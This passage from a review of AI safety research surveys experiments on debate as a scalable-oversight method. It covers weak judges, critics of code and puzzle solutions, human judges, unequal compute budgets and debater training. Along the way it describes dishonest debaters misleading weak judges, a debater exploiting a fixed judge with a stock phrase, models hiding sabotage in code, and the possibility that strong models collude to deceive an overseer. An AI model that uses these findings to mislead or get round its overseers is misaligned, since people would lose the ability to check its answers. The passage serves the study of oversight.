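
A simplified model shows how this affects the trend. Let f be the chance that the honest debater finds the decisive flaw in its opponent's case, and s the chance that the judge then sides with the honest debater. If the honest debater does not find the flaw, the judge guesses. The judge's accuracy is

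f·s + (1 − f)/2.

Each increase in f raises accuracy by s − 1/2 times as much. Suppose stronger debaters raise f from 40% to 80%.

| Chance that the judge recognises the flaw (s) | Accuracy at f = 40% | Accuracy at f = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (for example, a decisive quotation) | 68% | 86% |
| 75% | 60% | 70% |
| 55% | 52% | 54% |

A judge that could get 75% right alone would do worse with debate in the last two rows, however much the debaters improved. In the last row, the trend would also be too small for most experiments to detect. s is fixed in the model, but a stronger dishonest debater may also hide the flaw better. If that lowers s fast enough, accuracy falls as both debaters improve.

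The transcripts suggest that the judge is often the problem. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about formal logic that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, although the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw. Improving the honest debater would not help much in those cases. They also read 12 wrongly decided debates about common misconceptions, where the causes were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

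*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers some further evidence that weak judges struggle with conflicting arguments. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge was 6.3 percentage points more accurate with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. The authors think that stronger judges can learn from the conflict. These figures come from a single pair of models. A format that relies on cooperation would also be risky if one of the models wanted to mislead the judge.

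### Critics on code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on reasoning gaps. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. One copy of a model, the solver, wrote an answer, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the solver defended its answer without a critic.

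The table shows the critic's effect on macro-F1, a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally. For a sample the researchers reviewed, the last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem on its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate (95% interval) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
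| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 0.140 (0.105 to 0.178) | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 0.140 (0.061 to 0.227) | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 0.157 (0.062 to 0.258) | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 0.014 (−0.009 to 0.037) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.002 (−0.034 to 0.031) | 67% / 53% |

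The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which pairs improved. On code, the large Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair both had a gap of about 9 percentage points, but only the Qwen pair improved. The smaller Qwen pair had a wider gap of 13 points and did not improve.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge's score after hearing the critic came within 3 points of the critic's own. In the two pairs that did not gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The debater in all five pairs was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough to produce a gain.

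The judge also had to do its own checking. The two judges that failed to gain often just summarised what the critic had said. But in these pairs the critic also had nothing to teach the judge, so the experiment does not show which problem mattered more. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairs. Their test could also have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points in the two unsuccessful pairs.

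A good critic can give the judge evidence that works almost like a quotation, such as an input that makes a program produce the wrong output, or an example grid that doesn't fit the solver's rule for a puzzle. The judge still has to work through the case, but that is much easier than solving the problem. This may be why debate worked here with nothing hidden from the judge. In the successful pairs, debate helped mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers, with the rate falling by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right answers about as often as before.

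The researchers tested how much the judge mattered by keeping the code debates by the larger Qwen model and replacing the 35B judge with a copy of the debater. The consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81, but the debate score stayed at about 0.84, so the gain from debate shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. When a critic is present, verdict quality seems to depend mostly on the critic, so better debaters should help as long as they are better at recognising mistakes.

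That conclusion may not extend to dishonest debaters. The critic in these experiments could agree with the solver, so it did not have to attack right answers. A judge that follows this critic closely does well because the critic is usually right. If the critic had to argue against every answer, following it closely would lead the judge to reject right ones. The results show that a weak judge can use a stronger model's honest assessment, but they provide little evidence about how much extra skill helps a debater who is trying to mislead.

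The gain from debate also depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the solver's defence and verify the answer itself, and the 35B judge sometimes responded by inventing counterexamples with arithmetic errors. With simpler instructions, its consultancy score rose to 0.77 and the gain fell by half, to 0.073. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower estimate more reliable for this pair. But the simpler instructions made gpt-oss-20B worse, partly because it more often gave verdicts in a format the software could not read.

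### Rebuttals, extra consultants and faulty answer keys

The speeches after the critic's first assessment made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and that assessment gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. This fits the earlier finding by Kenton and colleagues that extra rounds do not help. A critic that is free to agree with the answer says in its first assessment whether it thinks the answer is wrong, so judges know this before the rebuttals, which are meant to expose lies. The experiment involved no training, and debaters trained to win might make better use of the later rounds.

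Adding compute without an opponent did not have the same effect. When two independent consultants each defended their own answer, the 35B judge improved by only 0.021, which could be chance, and Qwen3-4B got worse by 0.056. A second consultant gives the judge more to read but no independent check on the answer.

Elasky and colleagues also tried mathematics, but only in pilot debates that they did not score. In one, the solver gave the wrong answer, 300, to a competition problem about sharing candy among 25 students, and the critic declared the reasoning sound and the arithmetic verified. In another, the final answer was right, but the critic accepted a crucial step without checking it. The researchers concluded that marking only the final answer is a poor way to test whether debate rewards good reasoning, and they left mathematics out of their main results.

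Strong debaters can also expose errors in the answer key. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the answers marked as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this apparent failure of debate to the benchmark. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last, but for January 1 to 10 the test accepted only nine entries instead of ten. As debaters improve, experimenters will need better answer keys, or they may count a correct argument as a successful deception.

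### Why people gained from debates that did not help weaker models

In their 2026 study of little-known developments in science and technology, Carro and colleagues varied the judges but always used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. They wrote ten specific questions on each of ten topics. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the wrong answer. Each debate had three rounds of at most 100 words per side. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments, and each judged one debate.

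The table shows how often judges chose the right answer before and after the debate, without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
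| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

Part of the difference comes from what the models and people knew and believed before the debates. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from the debates. People knew much less, and many of them started with a false belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when it has to overturn an existing belief.

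Accuracy is also easier to improve when it starts below 50%. If a debate merely confused people until they chose at random, their accuracy would rise from 41% to 50%, while a model that started at 85% would get worse. About 92 people appear to have judged these debates, based on the percentages, and 58% accuracy in a group that small is not clearly better than guessing. But another group read debates before discussing them with other participants, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%. Confusion cannot explain that gain, although it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a combined sample of human judges, those who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall, so people do seem to have learned something from the debates.

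To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed some judge models to hold a false belief about the topic. Over the debate, the share of correct answers rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had told the judges to respond from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some models may have given more weight to staying in character, which makes them a poor substitute for people who are honestly mistaken.

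The size of the gap between judge and debater may matter too. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, while the small open models cannot assess its arguments. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 7B. Human judges are harder to rank against the models. They know less about these topics but may be better at following a dispute. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers mostly train models to answer questions, not to judge debates. The study did not vary the debaters, so it cannot show whether people would gain more from stronger ones.

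### What else changes with the model

Replacing a debater with a better model also changes the debater's knowledge. On questions about chemistry or law, a stronger model can supply facts that the judge lacks, so the judge's accuracy may rise even if the model is no better at exposing false arguments. General knowledge helps little with the fictional stories that Khan and colleagues used, but even there the trend reflects both reading skill and skill in argument.

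Better models may also have had more training in honesty. If that training makes newer models worse at arguing the dishonest side, the truth advantage will grow with each generation, even if lying has not become any harder for a model willing to do it. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with models trained only to be helpful.

A judge's preferences can distort the measure of debater strength. In the mathematics replication, GPT-4o was one of the most capable of the seven debaters, but both Llama judges ranked it last, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked it sixth, and GPT-4o itself ranked it fifth. Both OpenAI judges ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, and the Llama 2 7B judge preferred the larger Llama 2 13B. A high rating in that experiment may reflect a style the judge likes, or similarity to the judge, as much as good mathematics, so such ratings could easily fail to predict accuracy.

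Comparing models from one family and generation removes some of these differences. The replication contains one such pair, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, and all four judges ranked the larger model higher. Its size seems to have made it more persuasive, but an overall ranking cannot show whether it gained more when arguing for right answers or wrong ones.

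## Experiments that strengthen one side more than the other

Upgrading both debaters together cannot show how much compute a dishonest debater needs to match an honest one. No published experiment with language models seems to have raised the honest and dishonest budgets independently until the two sides were evenly matched. The closest experiments make some other pair of players unequal. Liu and colleagues, for instance, strengthened only one side's rhetoric, and people's verdicts moved towards that side whether it was right or wrong.

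Arcadia Alignment ran the most detailed of these experiments in 2026, with separate budgets for a solver and a critic. The critic is the honest side only when the solution is wrong, so a bigger critic budget helps the honest side on wrong solutions but hurts it on right ones. The bigger budget makes the solver more accurate only if the extra critiques discredit wrong solutions more than right ones.

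### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

The tree for one question has 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which makes 50,000 complete debates. The prompts forbid the critic from conceding that a solution is right and the solver from conceding that it is wrong. A weaker judge reads each debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct, without any reasoning. The judge's score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

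Writing the debates costs roughly $500, and judging them adds only about $3. The experimenters then calculate the effect of selection from the finished tree.

Suppose the solver draws n solutions from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. If k is a solution's rank, counted from the lowest score, the chance of keeping that solution is

(k/N)^n − ((k−1)/N)^n.

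The first term is the chance that every draw has rank k or lower. The second is the chance that every draw ranks below k, meaning the solver never drew this solution. In a pool of four with n = 2, the chances from the lowest score to the highest are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, compared with 4/16 each without selection.

The critic follows the same rule with the ranking reversed, because lower scores favor it. Suppose four critiques of a wrong solution leave the judge with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. A randomly chosen critique leaves an average score of 0.50, and the stronger of two draws leaves an average of 0.36. Each solution's new score is the average left by the critic's selected critiques, and the solver selects among its solutions by those scores. If there are rebuttals, the calculation starts with them, and the solver picks the ones that raise the score most.

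An invented pool of four solutions shows how the two selections interact.

| | Judge alone | After a typical critique | After the stronger of two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Solution B (right) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Solution C (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Solution D (right) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Average score of the solver's pick, n = 2 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
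| Chance that the pick is right, n = 2 | 37.5% | 75% | 75% |

A solver that picked at random would be right half of the time. Selecting by the judge's score alone makes it less accurate, because the judge gives the highest score to solution A, which is wrong. A typical critique moves both right solutions above both wrong ones. The stronger critiques lower every score further but don't change the order, so the critic gets better at winning without making the solver more accurate.

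### What the critic added

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three sets. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 contains puzzles on coloured grids, and miniF2F contains theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both solver and critic, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model. To leave room for improvement, Arcadia kept only questions that Sonnet solved in one to four of eight attempts.

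| Change | Programming | Grid puzzles | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select solutions by the judge's score, with no critic | Solver gets worse | Solver improves by about 20 points | Signs of judge exploitation |
| Add a critic | Better | Better | Better |
| Strengthen the critic | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Add a rebuttal | Better | Better | Worse |
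| Strengthen the rebuttal | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |

On the programming problems, selection against the judge alone raised the win rate while accuracy fell. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern when they optimized against an imperfect scoring model, and on these problems it appeared with 20 samples or fewer. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. In some results with a critic, accuracy began to fall again at the highest levels of selection, so the critic may only have delayed the problem.

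Choosing the strongest of ten critiques gave almost the same solver accuracy as using typical ones. The pattern was similar with GPT-5.4-mini or GLM-5.2 as the debater and with two other open models as the judge. It also held on a random sample of 30 questions that Sonnet solved sometimes but not always, although rebuttals helped more on the grid puzzles in that sample.

The gains from rebuttals are surprising because Elasky and colleagues, who also used code and grid puzzles, found that speeches after the first critique made no measurable difference. One likely reason for the difference is that their critic could agree with the solver. Arcadia Alignment's critic has to attack even correct solutions, so it must invent flaws in them, and the solver can expose these only in the rebuttal. If the solution is a program, the solver can do so by tracing the code on the input that supposedly breaks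 it. The measures also differed, with Elasky and colleagues scoring the judge's verdicts and Arcadia Alignment scoring the selected solutions.

Rebuttals lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs and raised the solver's win rate more than in the other two sets. Arcadia Alignment does not explain this. A solver defending a proof may mostly assert things like "this lemma exists in the library" or "this command finishes the goal". A weak judge cannot check such claims without running Lean, so it may side with whoever sounds more certain.

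### Letting the solver think for longer

Debate adds text as well as an opponent, so the solver might have improved just as much with more time to think. To test this, Arcadia Alignment generated new solutions with a thinking budget equal to the longest critique and rebuttal combined. The solver improved in all three sets before any selection, but on two of them, selecting by the judge's score still led to overfitting. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, while longer thinking did better on Lean proofs.

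This control rules out the simplest explanation, that a solver with a few thousand more tokens would have done as well, but it does not equalise total compute. Even with a "typical" critic, each solution's score is an average over 50 critiques, and with rebuttals it draws on 1,000 debates, while the longer-thinking solver got the equivalent of one. Whether that is unfair depends on when the compute is used. The developer runs the critics only during training and then deploys the solver without them, whereas longer thinking adds compute to every answer.

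A token limit can also distort a control in the other direction, making debate look better than it is. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared small language models that debate each other, without a judge, to a control in which one model answers nine times and the most common answer wins. On a set of hard science questions, a software error had limited eight of the 23 models to 4,096 thinking tokens instead of 40,960. The error lowered the control's scores most, because its answers often broke off in the middle of a derivation. When those models ran again with the full budget, the control gained up to 34 points. Nineteen of the 23 comparisons then showed no significant difference between debate and the control. Of the other four, two favored debate and two favored the control.

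Arcadia Alignment also gave the judge more compute on the programming problems, letting it reason before answering and sampling it eight times per debate. This made the solver more accurate when there was no critic but changed little else. A page of criticism from Sonnet helped this judge more than its own extra reasoning did.

### A counterexample found and one out of reach

Strengthening the critic did change results on individual questions, making the solver more accurate on five of the ten programming problems and less accurate on at least one. Judging from the transcripts, the effect seems to depend on whether the critic can find a specific input that makes the program fail.

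In one of the five problems, a network has N arms of length M that meet at a central point. Someone starts at the centre and moves to a random neighbouring point at each step, and the program has to calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The solver had guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) because it gives the right answer, 20, for the problem statement's example of two arms of length two.

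In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on two arms of length one and correctly calculated a true average of 6. The formula also gives 6, so the critic could only insist that it must fail somewhere else, and the judge's score stayed at 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic tested the same input but wrongly calculated a true average of 4 and declared the formula broken, and the judge's score fell to zero.

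The sum is wrong in both critiques. The first step always leads to one of the two ends, and getting from there to the other end takes four steps on average, so the true value is 5. The stronger critique was right that the program fails on this input, but its explanation was wrong. With two arms, the true average is 5M², but the formula gives 4M² + 2M. The two agree only when M is 2, which is the case the solver had checked.

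This makes the example less reassuring. Selection favors critiques that lower the judge's score, and a confident report of a mismatch lowered it even though the critic had miscalculated. A similar miscalculation might lower a correct program's score just as much. The solver could rebut it by redoing the sum, but only if it got the sum right.

The other problem asks for the best output a factory can achieve within a budget, given two types of machine for each stage of production. The solver's program looks for the cheapest mix by repeatedly comparing two options and discarding part of the range. This works if the cost falls to a single low point and then rises, but the factory has to buy whole machines, so the cost moves in jumps and can have several low points.

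The strongest critique correctly identified this flaw but gave no input that triggers it. It worked through two examples, made arithmetic mistakes in both, and concluded each time that the program's result was right. It ended by saying that a case with more steps could go wrong. Stronger selection of the critic made the solver less accurate on this problem.

Small inputs like this exist. Suppose one type of machine processes 10 items and costs 100, another processes 3 items and costs 10, and the factory needs to process 21 items. Seven of the cheaper machines would be enough and would cost 70, but the program returns a mix that costs 140. A judge could confirm this with a few multiplications. Finding the example takes a search, because the program gives the right result on most small inputs.

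In this case, all of the honest side's effort goes into the search, and extra samples help only if each has a reasonable chance of success. If a single critique has a 10% chance of finding a failing input, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten critiques will find one. If a single critique has a 0.1% chance, ten critiques raise it to only 1%. In the second case, there will rarely be a true critique to select, so selection will favour whichever vague attack sounds most damaging.

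### Averaging critiques or picking the strongest

Extra critiques can help in two ways. Averaging the judge's scores over many critiques reduces the noise from any single debate, and choosing the most damaging critique strengthens the critic. The original comparison didn't separate these effects, because even the unselected critic benefited from averaging. A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post separated them by using the same number of critiques for each method. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique had a minimal one except on the programming problems with rebuttals. According to the comment, scoring solutions this way also beat majority voting among them by about 20 points.

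To see why averaging can do better, suppose the judge's score after a critique averages 0.6 for right solutions and 0.5 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across critiques.

| Critiques of each solution | How the score is set | Chance that a right solution outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single score | 64% |
| 10 | Average of the ten scores | 87% |
| 10 | Lowest of the ten scores | about 73% |

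The lowest score falls by about the same amount for right and wrong solutions, so it does not widen the gap between them. It is also noisier than the average score. Picking the strongest critique helps when wrong solutions occasionally receive a very damaging critique and right ones do not, as when the critic has a real counterexample. This fits the one exception in the follow-up, programming, where a counterexample is decisive and the rebuttal lets the solver refute a false one.

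Irving and colleagues expected debate to work through the strongest-critique effect, in which an opponent looks for the weakest point in a case. Averaging requires only several partly independent opinions, not an opponent with a strategy. It may also help less in training than in these experiments, because reinforcement learning already averages over many noisy verdicts.

A toy experiment on images supports the same conclusion. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* (2026), a weak judge classifies an image from four of its 36 cells, and the other players choose which cells it sees. A consultant names a class and reveals the cells that best support it. In debate, an adversary chooses some of the cells to undermine that class. A program calculates the players' best moves exactly, so they do not have to learn them. The experimenters vary the optimization pressure with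 a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few options instead of always taking the best one.

The judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and then kept fixed. As the pressure rose, the consultant's accuracy fell on all six sets of images, by 3.1% to 22.8%, while debate's accuracy held steady. At full pressure, debate was ahead by 4.8% to 22.9%. But it never did more than 2.9% better than a consultant under no pressure, which in effect goes by the judge's average opinion over random sets of cells. The opposing debater stopped the judge from being exploited but added little information.

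Training the judge on the evidence that the players choose removed most of the difference. On handwritten digits, a judge that saw only the revealed cells then reached 95.8% accuracy in consultancy and 92.3% in the best version of debate. This suggests that much of debate's advantage with a fixed judge comes from protecting it against selected evidence, and that training the judge on the players' selections can provide part of that protection, although developers have less scope to retrain human judges.

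### How large an effect ten questions could hide

Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that stronger critics help. When it plotted solver accuracy against the solver's and critic's budgets for the programming problems, strengthening the critic appeared neutral or harmful without rebuttals and mildly helpful with them, at least when the solver's budget was large. The experimenters repeatedly resampled the questions, solutions and critiques and recalculated the result, but the 95% intervals were too wide to show whether the mild benefit was real.

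The method has the least statistical power where an effect would be largest. With little selection among solutions, even a perfect critic can't raise accuracy much. If the solver is right in 40% of its attempts, a judge that never errs would raise best-of-2 accuracy only to 64%. Light selection among critiques hardly changes the scores, and stronger selection makes the result depend on fewer texts. At m = 10, the five strongest of the 50 critiques carry 65% of the weight, and the calculated score is about as noisy as a plain average over ten critiques.

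The number of questions is a tighter limit. Suppose the true benefit of a stronger critic varies between programming problems with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With ten problems, the 95% interval for the average would extend about 11 points either way. An experiment of that size could easily miss a real gain of 5 points, which would be valuable in training.

The debates may also have been too easy. On programming and grid puzzles, selecting solutions with a critic and a rebuttal brought the solver close to the highest accuracy its 50 attempts allowed, so a better critic could add little. Arcadia Alignment suggests using harder questions or much more selection among solutions, because a stronger critic may matter only once the solver has learned to get past an ordinary one. A more heavily optimized critic could also get better at misleading the judge, and in training runs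 by Kenton and colleagues, the critic swayed the judge easily.

An experimenter could use the same data to estimate how many tries a dishonest critic needs compared with an honest one. For right solutions, they would count how many critiques a dishonest critic needs, on average, to bring the judge's score below one half. They would then do the same for an honest critic attacking wrong solutions. If the dishonest critic needed 20 tries and the honest critic needed two, lying would take ten times as many tries on those questions. Arcadia Alignment has not reported these counts, though it offers the transcripts on request.

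### More samples or longer thinking

Drawing more critiques is only one way to give a critic more compute, and the factory problem shows its limits. The debaters had no private reasoning, so each critique started the search for a failing input from scratch, and none could finish it. One critique with ten times as many reasoning tokens might have found the input that ten short ones missed.

The closest evidence on unequal reasoning budgets comes from small development tests in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), which did not involve a debate before a judge. Critiques capped at an eighth or a sixteenth of the token budget stopped in the middle of their reasoning and returned no verdict. One critique at a low-effort setting used 58,173 tokens to produce 255 characters. Another presented a different answer as established fact on a problem the solver had got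 right in all three attempts. The researchers decided to give their judges full budgets and the same effort setting as the solver.

If critics behave like this in debates, the returns to compute jump at some threshold. Below it, a critic produces nothing useful or makes confident mistakes, and above it, the critic can settle the question. A ratio between the honest and dishonest budgets would then depend heavily on which side of the threshold each budget falls. This is a reason to vary both budgets over a wide range rather than rely on one comparison.

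### When the gap is between the judge and the debaters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* covers another kind of imbalance, in which both debaters improve and the judge does not. The researchers measured the general ability of 13 language models by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. They then had the models judge each other's debates and gave each model two further Elo ratings, one as a judge and one as a pair of debaters. The judge wins if it chooses the right answer, and otherwise the debaters win as a pair.

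The researchers expected skill at a particular game to depend on general ability in three stages. A model that is too weak to play has a constant low rating. Above that threshold, its rating in the game rises linearly with general ability, until the model plays as well as anyone can and the rating levels off. The slope of the middle stage is how much the game rating rises for each point of general ability.

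On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but the debaters' capability did not affect how hard they were to judge. The results were similar for short stories and formal logic, while on a set of yes-or-no questions capability made little difference for either judges or debaters. Since the same model argues both sides, the lack of a debater effect means that the honest and dishonest copies gained about equally from extra ability. The tournament by Khan and colleagues found a gain for the honest side on the same kind of stories. The experiment described here used only 20 questions from each set, so it could have missed a trend of that size.

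General ability had different effects in other games. When one model hid a flaw in a program and another looked for it, ability helped the model hiding the flaw more, mainly because better models more often produced a sabotaged program that worked at all. Among the sabotaged programs that worked, those by better models were no harder to detect. In Mafia, a party game in which one player secretly eliminates the others, ability helped the players looking for the culprit more than it helped the culprit.

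The researchers used the fitted lines to predict how well a weak model could oversee a much stronger one through a chain of intermediate models. The weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time, the chain succeeds 64% of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, the predicted success rates were:

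| Game | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in programs | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's large lead over the other games is weak evidence of how well it works. The researchers note that a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. At a 400-point gap, debate's success rate is less than two percentage points above guessing.

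As the gap widens further, debate's predicted success rate levels off near 50%. Because the debaters' line is nearly flat, the judge's chance of success in any one debate depends almost entirely on its own ability. On these fits, a wide gap is a problem because the judge is weak, and making the debaters stronger does little further harm.

The 400-point figure is also an extrapolation. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no judge faced debaters rated more than 274 points above it. The prediction assumes that the lines stay straight beyond that range and that the two debaters keep opposing each other, but the researchers note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

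## Training debaters to win with assigned answers

The debaters in the experiments described so far did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Two studies have used such verdicts to train debaters with assigned answers, both on the kind of hidden stories that Khan and colleagues used. Judges became more accurate in both studies, but the debaters' improvement was the reason only in the second.

### Anthropic's first training runs

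The 2023 update from Anthropic, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes training on 1,586 questions, with another 500 held back for testing. In each debate, two copies of Claude 2 wrote one argument apiece without seeing each other's. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so the researchers settled for opening statements that anticipate likely objections.

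The judge reads both arguments and gives each answer a score, called a logit. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 0.5, the reward is 1.5 for the argument for A and −1.5 for the argument for B. One model writes both arguments, so it learns from both the winning and the losing one.

In the first runs the judge stayed fixed, and the debater soon found a trick that persuaded it. When the debater had to defend the wrong answer, it first conceded that the right one might seem correct "at first glance" and then claimed that a closer look favoured its own. The researchers then trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers, and the trick stopped being a problem.

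A judge trained with an answer key can learn that a certain phrase tends to come with wrong answers. The phrase then stops misleading the judge, but accuracy could also rise without the judge getting any better at weighing evidence. That improvement might disappear on questions where nobody has an answer key and the debaters have other habits. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same experiments, Bowman (2023) calls transfer to harder and less familiar subjects a big open question.

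After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on the held-back questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, which trained on the same questions but saw no arguments, stayed at about 67%. Bowman puts the debaters' gain at about 100 Elo points, enough to beat an unoptimized debater 64% of the time. Bowman finds it encouraging that accuracy rose even though dishonest debaters were getting better.

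But the accuracy figures are averages over debaters of all strengths, and they differ only in how much training the judge had received. For any given judge, Anthropic found no strong relationship between accuracy and the debaters' skill. The improvement therefore came from training the judge. Anthropic suggests in the update that the models of the time were too weak to show a trend.

It also compares debates in which one side was stronger than the other, which bears more directly on how much lying disadvantages a debater. Accuracy depended heavily on which side had the stronger debater, though less so with the trained judge. A rough calculation shows what would happen if only the dishonest debater got the 100 Elo points from training. An accuracy of 73.1% means that the honest side leads by about 174 points, so its lead would shrink to 74 and the judge would be right about 60% of the time.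 With the trained judge, the lead would shrink from 217 to 117 and accuracy would be 66%.

On these figures, 50 steps of training would not have let a dishonest debater overtake an untrained honest one. But the blind judge's 67% corresponds to about 123 points, so more than half of the honest side's lead came from how plausible the answers looked before anyone argued for them.

### A fixed judge and a small debater

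In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. They first fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on 1,611 transcripts of debates and consultancies from earlier studies, labelled with the verdicts of human judges. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong. They wanted a judge that was harder to persuade and whose confidence matched its accuracy. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained to persuade it.

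The debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 adapted to read long texts. The researchers first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo. They then used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely.

The pairs came from branching self-play. In the first of two rounds, one debater writes two alternative speeches and its opponent writes one. Each alternative starts its own version of the debate, and in each version the same debater again writes two alternatives in the second round. This gives four complete debates. Suppose the judge ends up 70% and 50% confident in the debater's answer in the two debates that began with the first opening, and 60% and 40% confident in the other two. The first opening's score averages 60% and the second's averages 50%, which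 gives one pair. Comparing the second-round alternatives within each version gives two more, for three in total.

An opening speech therefore scores well only if the debater's case holds up after the opponent replies to it, which is not true of best-of-N scoring against a placeholder.

Ordinary DPO records only which of two speeches was better. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use the size of the difference. If r0 and r1 are the scores of speeches y0 and y1, the target for training is

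P = σ(γ(r0 − r1)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

They set γ to 7 for debate. The two openings above scored 0.6 and 0.5, so P is 67%, whereas ordinary DPO would use 100%. If the scores were only one percentage point apart, P would be 52%, and the model would learn almost nothing from the pair.

The model's own preference between the speeches is

Pθ = σ(β[ln(πθ(y0)/πref(y0)) − ln(πθ(y1)/πref(y1))]),

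where πθ(y) is the probability that the model in training writes speech y, πref(y) is the probability that the model before DPO writes it, and β is 0.5. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the two,

−P ln Pθ − (1 − P) ln(1 − Pθ),

which is lowest when Pθ equals P. For the two openings, that happens once the first has become about four times as likely, relative to the second, as it was before DPO. A narrow win thus leads to a modest change. A small extra term raises the probability of the better speech itself, because the model could otherwise meet the target by making both speeches less likely.

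The researchers tested models from different stages of training on 433 new questions. Against the average of these models, the model that had only imitated speeches would win 31% of the time and the fully trained model 67%. In debates between those two, the fully trained model won 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the same training (p < 10⁻⁶). The debaters' improvement probably caused this rise, since neither they nor the judge had used an answer key and the judge had never trained on their speeches.

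Consultants also learned to persuade. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and about 50% after training, but its accuracy showed no clear trend. The contrast with debate is tentative because the consultancy results were noisy. When the researchers trained separate models for a single round, the judge's accuracy rose with the consultants' skill in two of the three forms of consultancy, although not significantly.

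### What an opponent adds

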